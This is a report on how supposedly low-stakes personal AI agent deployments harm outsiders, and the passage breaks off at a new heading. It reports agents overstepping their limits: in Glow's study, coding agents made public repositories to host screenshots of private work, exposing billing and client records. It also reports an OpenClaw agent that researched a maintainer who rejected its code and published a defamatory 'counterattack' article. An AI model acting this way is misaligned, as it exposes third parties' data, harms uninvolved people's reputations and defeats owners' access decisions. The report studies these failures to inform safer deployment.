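# When low-stakes AI agent deployments stop being low-stakes: how their errors reach other people

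## What is being assumed when an AI agent is called low-stakes?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, using tools and accounts, and deciding its own next steps. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent asked to "fix the bug in my calendar app" opens the files, changes them, runs the program to check whether the change worked, and tries again if it did not. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages.

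Many people run agents on their own computers. Anthropic's Claude Code works on a software project's files, often from a terminal on a laptop. OpenClaw, a free and open-source assistant that Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025, runs on its user's machine and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram and Signal. In this report, a personal deployment is an agent that one person or a small team runs on their own machine or accounts, including an employee's agent on a work laptop. The owner is the person or firm that starts the agent and whose authority it uses. A third party is anyone affected who neither runs the agent nor agreed to its use, such as a customer or a stranger.

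Owners often think of these deployments as low-stakes because they assume that if the agent makes a mess, they will only lose an evening cleaning it up. Whether that is true depends less on the size of the task than on what the agent is connected to.

### One ordinary coding task

Suppose a developer has written a program that turns a folder of recipes into a shopping list, and a few hundred people use it. One of them reports that it misreads fractions, so the developer asks an agent to fix the bug and goes to cook dinner.

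The agent starts in the repository, which stores the project with its full history of changes and may be private or public. To run the program, the agent needs libraries that the project lists. It fetches them from a package registry such as npm, a public store from which developers' machines automatically install code, and the laptop then runs code written by strangers.

One of the tests calls an online recipe service, so the agent reads a settings file that contains a credential. A credential is a password, key or token that lets anyone who has it act on a service. Each one has a scope, the set of actions it permits, which stays the same whatever the task. A key that the developer made for reading recipes may also permit deleting them.

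The tests pass, and the agent writes its change straight to the main copy of the code on a hosting service. The developer works alone and allows this. On a shared project, the agent would open a pull request, a proposed change that others review before accepting it. Updating the main copy starts the release pipeline, which automatically tests, builds and publishes the software. The recipe program has no staging copy, a test version of the system that a company's pipeline might update before production, the live system customers use. The pipeline publishes the new version to the package registry, and users' computers begin to install it.

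A repair made on one laptop has reached several hundred, even though nothing has gone wrong. A program's software supply chain consists of the code, tools and services it depends on and the people who maintain them. The recipe program is part of other people's supply chains, even if its developer regards it as a hobby.

The agent didn't need unusual freedom either. *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, describes an "auto" mode in which the agent can install a project's declared libraries, read the usual credentials file and send a credential to its matching service, send changes to the project's repository, and open a pull request without asking the owner. A second model reviews many of the actions instead and blocks some kinds, such as direct deployments to production. By September 2026, auto mode was the default on three of Anthropic's subscription plans.

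### Five beliefs in one word

An owner who calls such a task low-stakes is relying on five beliefs. The division is this reference's own, and the five together are its "low-stakes assumptions":

- Limited reach: the agent touches only things that belong to its owner.
- Limited authority: the agent's credentials open only what the task needs.
- Reversible mistakes: somebody can undo whatever the agent gets wrong.
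- Timely notice: someone sees a mistake before it spreads.
- No outside reliance: nobody else depends on the result.

None of these assumptions fully holds in the recipe task. The agent's work left the laptop, so its reach was not limited. The key could delete as well as read. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot undo what a faulty one has already done on users' machines. Nobody was watching the agent, because the developer was in the kitchen. The developer knew that a few hundred people relied on the program but did not connect this with fixing fractions.

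If one of these beliefs is false, another can still limit the harm. Even when other people rely on the software, a faulty release does almost no harm if the developer spots the fault before anyone installs it. But a complete backup of the owner's laptop makes only the owner's losses reversible, not a stranger's. Owners tend to check reversibility by asking whether they could restore their own files, which doesn't show whether a third party could recover.

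An AI agent can fail without an attacker's involvement. This reference uses "safety failure" for an incident in which the agent erred and no attacker triggered the error. For example, the agent may have misread the request or mistaken the live database for the test copy. Attackers can use prompt injection, which is text from an outsider that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. Keeping strangers from messaging the agent does not prevent this. OpenClaw warned in its security guidance of May 2026 that the text can be in a web page, an email or a document that the owner asks the agent to read.

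### How people state the belief

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, states the belief plainly in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026). He accepts "vibe coding", which means building software with a model and never reading the code, for personal tools: "if there’s a bug it hurts only you, go ahead!" He calls the same practice grossly irresponsible for software that other people use, because the bugs then hurt them.

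The distinction is sound for the finished tool, but an agent also acts while it builds the tool. An agent writing a script that only one person will ever run may have that person's email password for an hour, and a mistake during that hour can affect people who will never see the script.

Willison's earlier advice already covered some of this. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who coined "vibe coding" in February 2025, thought it "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". A few weeks later Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, gave beginners a set of checks for whether a project is low-stakes enough to vibe code. They ask whether a bug could lose somebody money or damage their reputation, whether the code handles secrets or private data, whether it loads other people's services with requests, and whether it could run up a bill. These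 checks cover reach, authority and reliance fairly well but omit reversibility and notice, perhaps because the typical worry in early 2025 was bad code, which does nothing until someone runs it.

Projects can also stop being low-stakes over time. By May 2026 Willison admitted to no longer reading every line that agents wrote, even for production systems, and felt guilty about it. One explanation is what accident research calls the "normalization of deviance". Each time unreviewed code turns out fine, the developer trusts the next batch a little more, until they trust code they shouldn't have. An owner can start with a throwaway project and keep treating it as one after it has acquired users.

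Advice on permission prompts reflects the same belief in more technical terms. Claude Code can run with nearly all its prompts and safety checks switched off. The tutorial *Claude Code*, from the Gnosis Research Center, a computing group at the Illinois Institute of Technology, lists faster work on throwaway projects "where the blast radius is contained" as an advantage. It recommends keeping the prompts for normal work on anything the user cares about, and dropping them only in an isolated, disposable environment. This is sensible advice for protecting the user, but one of its examples of such an environment is a throwaway worktree, a second working copy of a repository on the same computer. A worktree protects the original files from a bad edit, but an agent working in one can still use the computer's network connection and the owner's credentials.

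Anthropic's manual is stricter, reserving the mode without checks for isolated environments, such as containers and virtual machines, in which the agent "cannot damage your host system". A container is one form of sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and accounts a program can reach. The manual also mentions cutting off internet access, which does protect outsiders, but the harm it names is to the owner's computer. On first use, a dialog asks the owner to accept responsibility for what the agent does without checks, but other people affected by its mistakes don't see that dialog. In older guidance on containers, Anthropic also cautioned that a malicious project could still steal anything accessible inside, including the credentials for Claude Code itself.

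In May 2026, OpenClaw's security guidance explicitly assumed a "single-user, personal-assistant model", with one trusted operator for each gateway, the program that connects the language model to the owner's chat accounts and tools. The current version, OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, widens this to "a single operator or a mutually trusting team". Under this model, the agent can run any command, read and write files, use network services, and message anyone on the chat accounts that the owner connects. In the standard setup, it runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval, which OpenClaw calls "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate user-experience choice. As of May, the owner had to switch on sandboxing.

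This design is coherent, and the project is candid about it. In its May guidance, it called OpenClaw "both a product and an experiment" and advised starting with the smallest access that works. The trust model determines who may give the agent orders, but not whom the agent's mistakes may reach. The default settings restrict incoming messages more than outgoing ones. According to the November 2026 version of OpenClaw's overview page, *Security*, the gateway normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and on most chat channels an unknown sender gets a pairing code instead of an answer. But an agent with access to the messaging tool can by default write across conversations and chat services. An owner therefore can't infer from "single trusted user" that only one person can get hurt.

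Anthropic's study of agent autonomy gives some indication of how closely owners watch their agents in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they step in when something looks wrong instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but interrupting works only if the owner is watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to sit through, but the longest 0.1% ran beyond 45 minutes at the start of 2026. The figures also date from before auto mode became the default on several plans, when users had to turn off step-by-step approval themselves.

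### Christiano's definition

A much more exact meaning of "low stakes" comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. They care only about its average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

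Christiano assumed low stakes to isolate one part of the alignment problem. If no handful of decisions can do much damage, developers need not foresee every tricky case. When the system behaves badly for a while in an unfamiliar situation, they can train it on what happened, and it improves. The total damage stays small because each decision does little harm. This assumes that retraining changes the system's behavior before anything irreversibly bad happens, which also means that the system must not be able to corrupt its own training or seize resources quickly.

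The formal version uses three quantities. Let T be the number of decisions that the system makes. Let ρ (rho) be an upper limit on how much any single decision can change the expected value of the outcome, assuming that the system decides well at every later step. Let k be the latency, the number of steps that pass before training on a decision can influence the system's behavior. The goal is a total result that falls short of a well-aligned system's by no more than a constant multiple of

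ρ × k × √T.

The limit on total loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions, T, because the system learns. Four times as many decisions allow only twice the total loss, so the average loss per decision falls. If nobody corrected the system, the loss could grow in proportion to T. The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining catches up, and Christiano notes that the limit is meaningful only when ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians can prove limits of this kind for convex learning problems, which are a simple class. Christiano argues, without a proof, that something similar should hold for neural networks.

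The owner of a personal deployment corrects an agent by revoking a key, withdrawing a release or changing a setting, not by retraining a model, so the mathematics applies only as an analogy, though a useful one. Limited reach, limited authority, reversible mistakes and the absence of outside reliance all keep ρ low, while timely notice keeps k low. As an illustration, if no action can cost anyone more than $1 and the owner reviews the agent's work after every 200 actions, the damage between reviews cannot exceed $200. If the owner then gives the agent a credential that can erase a customer's records, worth $100,000, equally frequent reviews no longer help, because a single action can cause the whole loss before the next review.

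Even when each decision is small, Christiano allows that a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people cannot understand what the system is doing. An owner who glances at a log each evening without understanding it has not shortened k, because frequent correction requires someone who can recognize a mistake.

Christiano and the developer with the recipe program also differ in whose losses they count. Christiano's measure of value includes whatever people care about, while the developer counts only their own lost evening. A deployment can therefore be low-stakes by its owner's standard and badly fail Christiano's test, even if both have added up the losses correctly.

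### A low error rate over a working year

Owners who accept all this may still answer that a good agent hardly ever makes a serious mistake. The following example is illustrative, and its error rate is invented, not measured. An agent takes 200 actions a day on 250 days a year, which makes 50,000 actions. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of affecting an outsider, an event that can be called a crossing. The expected number of crossings is

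50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5 a year.

If the errors are independent, an agent that is right 99.99% of the time has about a 0.7% chance (0.9999^50,000) of getting through the year without any. The chance that at least one error affects an outsider that year is therefore about 99.3%.

Even with a better agent, one with an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one crossing in the year is still 39%. At 1 in a million it drops to about 5%, which a single owner might reasonably accept. But third parties are exposed to everyone's agents, and a thousand owners whose agents had that lower error rate would together produce about 50 crossings a year.

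The weakest assumption in the calculation is that crossings are independent. Real mistakes repeat. A wrong setting, for example, keeps causing trouble until somebody changes it. If crossings came in batches of ten, the expected number would still be five a year, but the chance of a clean year would rise to about 61%, and every other year would bring at least ten crossings. An owner would therefore learn little from a clean first year.

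In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, Anthropic judged most actions to be low-risk and only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that matched this average would take about 400 irreversible actions in the 50,000 of the example. Most would do no harm, since an email that the owner wanted to send is irreversible too. The estimate is limited because a Claude model classified each action separately, and Anthropic could not reconstruct how actions combined into longer sequences. For example, sending a change to a repository looks reversible in isolation, but in the recipe task it published software to several hundred people.

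A low error rate alone cannot make a deployment low-stakes. The stakes also depend on how much damage a single action can do and how soon someone steps in. Five errors a year that reach other people are a nuisance if each is a clumsy comment on a stranger's project that the owner deletes the same afternoon, but even one is too many if it publishes a customer's medical file.

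## How do agents publish material that was meant to stay private?

Agents have published files that their owners wanted to keep inside the company. The fullest account is *PixelLeak*, a study published on September 29, 2026, by two researchers at the security company Glow. They found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organizations in public repositories on GitHub, where many companies keep their code. By Glow's account, agents had put the images there so that colleagues could review a change. These were safety failures, because no attacker prompted the agents.

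### A screenshot for the reviewer

Each case Glow examined began with a developer asking an agent to demonstrate a visual change. For example, if a button covers a line of text, the agent moves the button, opens a pull request, and adds screenshots from before and after the fix. The screenshots let reviewers see the change without running the program themselves.

A person can add images to a pull request by dragging them into it in a web browser. GitHub stores them with its own attachment service and keeps them private if the repository is private. Coding agents usually work from the command line, typing commands instead of clicking on pages. GitHub's command-line program could add only text to pull requests until September 1, 2026, when GitHub lifted the limit (GitHub, 2026). Developers had been asking for image uploads since 2020, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed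 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026).

Saving the screenshots as ordinary files in the private repository and displaying them in the pull request doesn't work either, because reviewers see broken images. GitHub loads such images through an intermediary server that doesn't log in as the reader, so it can't open a private file. An image stored outside the attachment service therefore appears only if anyone can load it. The agents in Glow's study created a second repository, made it public, and displayed the screenshots from there. Anyone could then download pictures of what the code did, although the code itself stayed private.

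Glow reproduced this in its laboratory. The researchers gave Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 5 model, a private project for a new version of the puzzle game Minesweeper. They asked the agent to change the header's color and show the result, and it created a public repository for two screenshots. In its recorded reasoning, the agent noted that the project was private and that images stored there would look broken. Reviewers had to see the images, and the project had to contain only its one web page. The agent concluded that it could meet both conditions only by hosting the images elsewhere, and wrote, "so I created a new public repo".

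The test showed that an ordinary request can lead to publication that nobody asked for. But it was one test of one model, on a project with an unusual restriction on which files it could contain. Glow says the model's reasoning is representative of agents at many of the affected organizations. That is hard to verify from outside, because a public repository contains the images but not the reasoning of whoever uploaded them. The Hacker News reported that the agents in the real cases came from several AI models, which Glow has not named. Some of those agents may have ended up publishing images in a different way, and a person may have uploaded some of the images.

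### Whose information the images showed

The affected organizations include one of the world's largest technology companies, a leading AI lab and a Fortune 500 travel company, none of which Glow names. Glow found the images in more than 900 repositories, although its short description of the study gives more than 1,000. The averages are roughly 43 images per organization and 14 per repository, but the agents at one company uploaded more than a thousand.

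One of the affected companies is a manufacturer that employs more than 100,000 people. A developer there wanted to know whether a repair to one of the company's own billing screens had worked, and had an agent test it. After the test, the agent set up a public repository under the developer's personal GitHub account and put its screenshots there for the reviewers. The screenshots showed billing records for a utility company. Glow began notifying organizations on September 9, and the images were still public when it contacted the manufacturer.

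The third party here is the utility, which did not run the agent and had no say in how its supplier's developer checked a screen. If the records also named the utility's own gas or water customers, they were third parties too. The developer had good reason to regard the task as minor, because checking a fix changes nothing in the billing system, but the risk came from what happened to be on the screen. Deleting the repository prevents new downloads but does not remove copies people have already made. The manufacturer can change a password that is legible in a screenshot, but the utility has no similar remedy for its billing history.

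Glow found something similar at a financial services firm, where screenshots showed an internal treasury and settlement console and a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client, also a third party. Two recordings showed the steps for moving money. At other companies, the images mainly exposed the firm's own unreleased features, which harms the firm rather than outsiders. Glow's total of 13,000 images includes both kinds, so it is not a count of images that harmed third parties.

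The total also calls for caution because Glow sells software that it says can stop agents from doing this, and it has not published how it found or counted the images. Nor has it said whether anyone other than its own researchers downloaded them. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, an article for a British technology advisory firm, accepts the mechanism but treats the totals as one company's count. That seems right, since GitHub confirmed the gap in its command-line program in an announcement, but nobody outside Glow has confirmed the figure of 13,000.

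### A public tool and a shared skill

Some agents didn't have to invent the workaround, because developers at about a third of the affected organizations ran the same small open-source tool for uploading screenshots. On first use, the tool creates a public repository in the user's account and stores the images there. In the README, the page that introduces the code, the developer warns users that the repository is public by default and that they should not upload credentials, internal dashboards or private data this way. Users can choose more private storage, but they have to set it up first.

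The same page offers the tool as a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads and follows, for more than 40 kinds of agent. Once the skill is installed, an owner only needs to ask for a screenshot on the pull request. Whoever installs the skill may therefore see the warning weeks before an agent posts a screenshot of a billing screen, and by then the owner may be thinking only about the fix.

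Glow reports that at several large organizations, the developer's agent found the tool and used it to get around GitHub's limit. Elsewhere, a developer may have chosen the tool and the agent merely run it, so some of the leak could come from a person's decision. In a heading, Glow attributes a third of the exposures to the tool, but its figure is the share of organizations where developers ran it. That doesn't establish how many of the images were published with the tool.

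This part of the study has some independent support. Glow counted over 100 public accounts that exposed internal work through the tool. The Hacker News ran its own check, which Heaton describes, and found about 130 public repositories that the tool had created. It also confirmed from the code that public storage was the default. These repositories can hold harmless pictures, so the check supports Glow's account of how the tool works better than its account of what leaked. Glow's count could also be too low, because it covers only images on GitHub. The tool sends images to an outside file-hosting site if the user isn't logged in to GitHub's command-line program and has set up no other storage.

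In early July 2026, agents working for several engineers at one software vendor began posting review screenshots publicly. Within a week, according to Glow, more than a dozen agents had turned the method into a skill, which they then applied to every development ticket (a written request for a piece of work). They uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings of the vendor's product, along with written summaries of features still weeks or months from release.

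The vendor seems to have borne most of the loss, but the case shows how quickly one bad solution can become routine. The first agents had to find a way around an obstacle, and any of them might have chosen a private workaround. Agents that loaded the skill started with the public one, so the thousand uploads were closer to one repeated mistake than to a thousand separate ones.

### The wrong audience

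The agents showed the reviewers the change, as their owners had asked, but also made it visible to people who should not have had access. A developer who writes "show the reviewers" doesn't specify who must be kept out, because a colleague would hardly need to be told.

Heaton argues that the agent broke no rule it had been given. It had a goal, met an obstacle, and had permission to create repositories. That is true of explicit rules, but whoever made the project private had already decided who may look at the work, and the agent in Glow's test had noticed that setting. It treated the setting as a technical reason why the pictures would not load. It did not infer that pictures of a private project should probably stay private too, even though, in that one run at least, it knew that the original repository was private and the new one was public.

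Checking the result would not necessarily have exposed the error, because a public image and a properly attached private one look identical to a reviewer. An agent or a developer can open the pull request to confirm that reviewers see the images, but someone has to think of a different check, such as opening the image's address without logging in, to confirm that nobody else can.

The agent was also wrong that public hosting was the only way. *gh-image* (2026), an add-on for GitHub's command-line program, used the website's own upload service, which kept images from private repositories private. One version dates from June 24, before the software vendor's agents began posting. By August 3 there was another private option. Sheldon (2026), in *How to programmatically upload attachments to GitHub Issues, Pull Requests, and Comments*, reported that an undocumented route into the attachment service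 accepted an ordinary command-line login. Sheldon did not know whether the route was new or had gone unnoticed, and suspected that it might be a mistake.

An agent could reasonably have missed both, since they were unofficial and, according to the README of the public screenshot tool, no programmatic way to upload existed. But other solutions didn't require the agent to find anything. As *How to add screenshots to every pull request* describes, the software company Ellipsis has agents post a link to a page that requires a login. GitHub cannot display the image inline, which Ellipsis says "is the point". The Minesweeper agent treated an image that failed to load as a defect to work around, but here it is a sign that the access control works. The agent could also have left the two files on the laptop and asked the developer to drag them into the browser.

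That last solution takes the developer perhaps half a minute, which helps explain why the problem appeared with agents. Dragging the picture into the browser was the easiest method for a person, and it kept the picture private. Creating a public repository would have been extra work. An agent on the command line couldn't use the browser but could easily create a repository. Sheldon recalls looking into automated screenshots around 2018 and finding a homemade system annoying to set up, because it needed a storage service and a second service to keep strangers out. A public repository doesn't need the second service because it is open to everyone.

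People also misjudge who can see their work when they publish whole applications. In May 2026, the Israeli security firm Red Access told the news outlet Axios about 380,000 publicly accessible items that people had made with Lovable, Replit and similar tools, which build software from a description. About 5,000 of the items, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Employees without security training had put internal tools online, often without basic access controls. These people usually knew they were putting something online but misjudged who could open it, whereas the developer at the manufacturer had asked only for a check of a billing screen.

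### Why audits and scanners missed the images

A company that keeps its code on GitHub normally has an organization account, which its administrators control and its security team can inspect. In 93% of Glow's cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so even a thorough audit of the organization account would have missed them. The company doesn't control personal accounts, and employees keep them when they leave. Glow therefore advises companies to start their search with a list of everyone who has contributed to their private code, including people who have left.

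Automated scanners missed the screenshots for a different reason. They search text for strings that look like credentials, such as a key that a developer pasted into the code or one that an agent saved in its file of approved commands. A person can read the client's name and the withdrawal amount in a screenshot, but a program that reads only text cannot. Even someone who opened the right repository could have overlooked the images. The public screenshot tool attached them to a release, GitHub's term for a packaged version that people can download, and files attached this way do not appear in the repository's ordinary file list.

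At the manufacturer, the agent ran on the developer's laptop and published through the developer's own account. To GitHub, this looked like an employee creating a personal repository, which programmers do all the time. The laptop was the best place to notice the agent publishing the material. Glow has a commercial interest in this point because it sells software for laptops, but that doesn't make the point wrong. A company could also step in earlier by requiring agents to ask before creating public repositories.

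Markovic (2026) reported in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that Glow's advice includes configuring agents so that they cannot work unattended. This would have given the developer a chance to object. But the developer would still have had to notice that a routine-looking request to create a repository for some images would make it public, and to remember what the images showed.

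### What GitHub changed

GitHub's command-line program has been able to attach images and videos to pull requests since September 1, 2026. GitHub presented this as a convenience and mentioned that coding agents could also use it. The change came eight days before Glow began notifying organizations and four weeks before Glow published the study, so it was not a response to the publication. To upload an image, a user or agent needs write access to the repository. At launch, the feature did not work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines, and everyone else had to install the new version of the program first.

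GitHub changed the feature again on October 23, adjusting how the program checks which apps' credentials may attach files, according to Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of release notices. Five days later it began a public trial of a way to attach agents' plans, research and other output to an issue, a page for discussing a bug or task. GitHub's *Issue artifacts are now in public preview* (2026) describes these attachments as context for coding agents and a lasting record for teams. They also give agents an official place for some material they might otherwise put elsewhere.

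An agent that meets the old obstacle for the first time now has a private route, so it has much less reason to publish anything. But the new feature doesn't affect images that are already public or instructions that agents have already saved. An agent that loads a skill from July will keep creating public copies until somebody edits or deletes the file, because the skill specifies where to put the screenshots and the agent has no reason to look for a better place.

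## Can an agent confined to its own machine still harm strangers?

The agents in Glow's study used developers' own laptops and accounts. A more careful owner can give an agent a separate computer and accounts, so that it never touches anything the owner values. The owner of an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun took this precaution, but in February 2026 the agent published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code.

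The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Developers download it about 130 million times a month. Most of the public evidence comes from four posts on his blog, starting with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

### From a closed contribution to a public attack

According to Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, a saved copy of the GitHub page, the agent opened its pull request on February 10, proposing a small change that would make matplotlib slightly faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the project accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved, and because the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners. He had found and measured the possible speedup himself and written instructions so that a newcomer could learn on something easy. This took longer than making the change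 would have.

Reports of when the closure happened differ by a day. A report from The Register, included in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates it to Tuesday, February 10. Mossdorf's *WTF*, an article for the German technology site heise, dates it to Wednesday. The agent said the whole episode, from submitting the code to publishing the attack, took two hours, so it may have run past midnight.

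After the pull request was closed, the agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him, and wrote an article of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It accused him of prejudice, attributed the closure to insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. It posted the article on its own website on February 11 and linked to it from the pull request. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), signed Rathbun, the agent listed these steps under the heading "Counterattack", including "Made it a permanent public record".

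The agent's main argument was that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speedup from Shambaugh but rejected the agent's 36% speedup. But the agent had taken the 36% figure in its pull request from the task description, which reported Shambaugh's own measurements. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from a person either. Someone who read only the agent's article could not have known any of this.

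The agent apologized a day after the article, according to Mossdorf, in a post admitting it had "crossed a line". It left the original article online and kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh published his first reply on February 12 and asked whoever ran the agent to contact him. The owner came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, which would be around February 17. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the owner's apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

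The harm the article did is hard to measure. Shambaugh called the attack ineffectual in his first post but effective in his second, because about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its website. That figure is his own impression from scattered discussions, and he reports no lost job or other lasting damage, though he spent hours that day writing a defense. As he points out, he was also unusually well prepared, since he already knew how these agents worked and recognized the author as one. Someone else might have thought an obsessive stranger had written the article.

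### What the owner set up

The owner's statement, which Shambaugh quotes, describes a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and had its own accounts so that it could not leak the owner's personal data. The owner also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. This protected the owner's privacy but also made each company less likely to notice that something was wrong.

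The owner asked the agent to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests. The owner also had it set its own reminders to look for projects, check for replies and answer them. The agent was to build a website and write there often about its work, because the owner preferred reading the site to receiving messages. The owner therefore supervised the agent through a public blog, though a private log would have worked equally well. Because the owner did not check the blog constantly, the agent's posts usually reached strangers before they reached the one person who might have objected.

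The owner reported supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the owner usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading the article beforehand. After the agent passed on the angry reactions, the owner told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

The owner also published the agent's personality file, a page of plain English that OpenClaw loads to define how an agent behaves. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when right, and to champion free speech. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. People often need elaborate tricks to make a model misbehave despite its safety training, and he found none in the file.

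The file contained one limit on what the agent could say: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." The agent broke the first part within hours of a routine rejection. An agent has to weigh an instruction like this against every other instruction in the file, and this one conflicted with "don't stand down." If the agent had lacked permission to publish, its interpretation of the file would have mattered much less.

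### How much the owner directed

Nobody has independently verified the owner's statement. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without being told to, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent, or produced it by prompting a chatbot.

The timing is the best evidence for the first possibility. Using public GitHub data, Shambaugh found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the article appeared eight hours in. The research and the long posts also came faster than a person could have produced them. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about the owner's role, because the owner could have sent a single sentence of instructions during the eighth hour without leaving a trace on GitHub.

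Other evidence is more directly about the owner, but weaker. The agent apologized and attacked nobody else, which does not fit well with an owner who wanted to cause trouble. The article stayed up after the apology, which suggests to Shambaugh that nobody was paying attention. But the owner waited six days, stayed anonymous and had a strong reason to play down their part. The owner's denial is also unclear, because Shambaugh quotes it as "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". This apparently leaves out a "not", since the sentences before and after are both denials.

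The agent also commented that its owner did not tell it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. That would support the owner's story, but the agent's comments are weak evidence because it claimed in the same discussion to have deployed itself.

Some observers were more skeptical from the start. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and points to Moltbook, a social network for agents where many of the supposed agents were people. Shambaugh cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that humans produced 54% of the activity there. That is a good reason to be suspicious of agents in general, but people went to Moltbook to watch agents perform, while this account had mostly been sending small fixes to scientific software. Willison, writing on February 12, thought the account did run on OpenClaw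 and was autonomous enough to have responded to the closure with its own article.

Even if the agent acted alone, the owner may have set it up to be combative. OpenClaw's standard personality file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it over time. The owner did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared, so either the owner or the agent may have written them. Shambaugh thinks the owner most likely supplied several lines, the agent edited and added some, and the owner supervised it only loosely.

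The attack was a safety failure if the agent chose it, or harassment by a person using an agent as a tool if the owner ordered it. Either way, confining the agent to a virtual machine did not protect Shambaugh. J. Nathan Matias (2026), who studies online communities, expects to see both kinds of case. In November he asked publicly whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by agents, and linked to one example, Shambaugh's.

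### What the virtual machine protected

The virtual machine and separate accounts worked as the owner intended, and there is no sign that the agent reached the owner's private files. They also nearly met one of the low-stakes assumptions, limited authority, because the agent had none of the owner's passwords and its accounts could do roughly what the task required.

The agent, however, could not do this task inside the machine. An agent that repairs other people's software has to download it, propose changes and answer the reviewers, so the owner gave it an internet connection and a GitHub account. The owner also gave it a website for progress reports. The agent used the website to publish the article attacking Shambaugh and the GitHub account to show it to the people who knew him. It did not need a security hole or a stolen password to do either.

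Neither permission depended on what the agent wrote. An agent can use a website that accepts bug reports to accuse a named person, and an account that lets it comment on code changes to insult the reviewer. From inside the virtual machine, harmful and harmless messages look alike because both are short texts sent to a service the owner had approved.

The harm then occurred outside the agent's machine. The owner could have deleted the virtual machine in seconds, but the article would have stayed on the website, where search engines and chatbots could find it. Shambaugh worried that a future employer might ask a chatbot about him and get the agent's version. Taking the article down would not have removed copies, as with Glow's screenshots.

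OpenClaw's design makes it easy to overlook the harm an agent can do to strangers. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes OpenClaw as "local-first", meaning that it keeps its data on the user's machine and has no central server between user and agent. This is good for the user's privacy, but an agent that keeps its files locally can still send messages to other people. Without a central server, no company could switch this agent off when Shambaugh complained. The agent's separate accounts kept the owner's name out of its work and also hid the owner's identity from Shambaugh, who had to appeal to the owner in public.

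Isolating an agent in a virtual machine limits what it can read and change outside that machine. Messaging permissions limit what it can send, to whom, under whose name, and whether a person sees the message first. An owner can apply either kind of limit without the other. In the table below, every row uses the same virtual machine and only the permissions differ.

| What an isolated agent may do | What a stranger could still suffer |
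|---|---|
| Work with no network connection | Nothing, until a person takes the result and uses it |
| Read websites but not post | Extra traffic on the sites it reads |
| Propose changes to one project | Wasted reviewing time, or abuse in the text of a proposal |
| Publish on its own website | False or hostile claims about anyone, open to everybody |
| Send email from the owner's account | Messages that the recipient believes the owner wrote |

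The third row is the difficult case for the owner of a coding agent. Without the website, MJ Rathbun could still have posted much of the same text as a comment on the pull request. Fewer people would probably have read it there, and the maintainers could have hidden it, but only a review before posting would have caught the content.

Cutting every connection would solve the problem but remove most reasons for running the agent. Béchard (2026), in *OpenClaw*, an article for Scientific American, quotes the complaint that the assistant's usefulness requires "punching holes through every boundary we spent decades building". He advises treating it like a new employee, with minimum permissions, clear rules and close supervision. MJ Rathbun's owner gave it a narrow job and few credentials but hardly supervised it. It could publish text that nobody had read first, and a firm would rarely let a new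 employee do that under its name.

### An assistant with access to the owner's inbox

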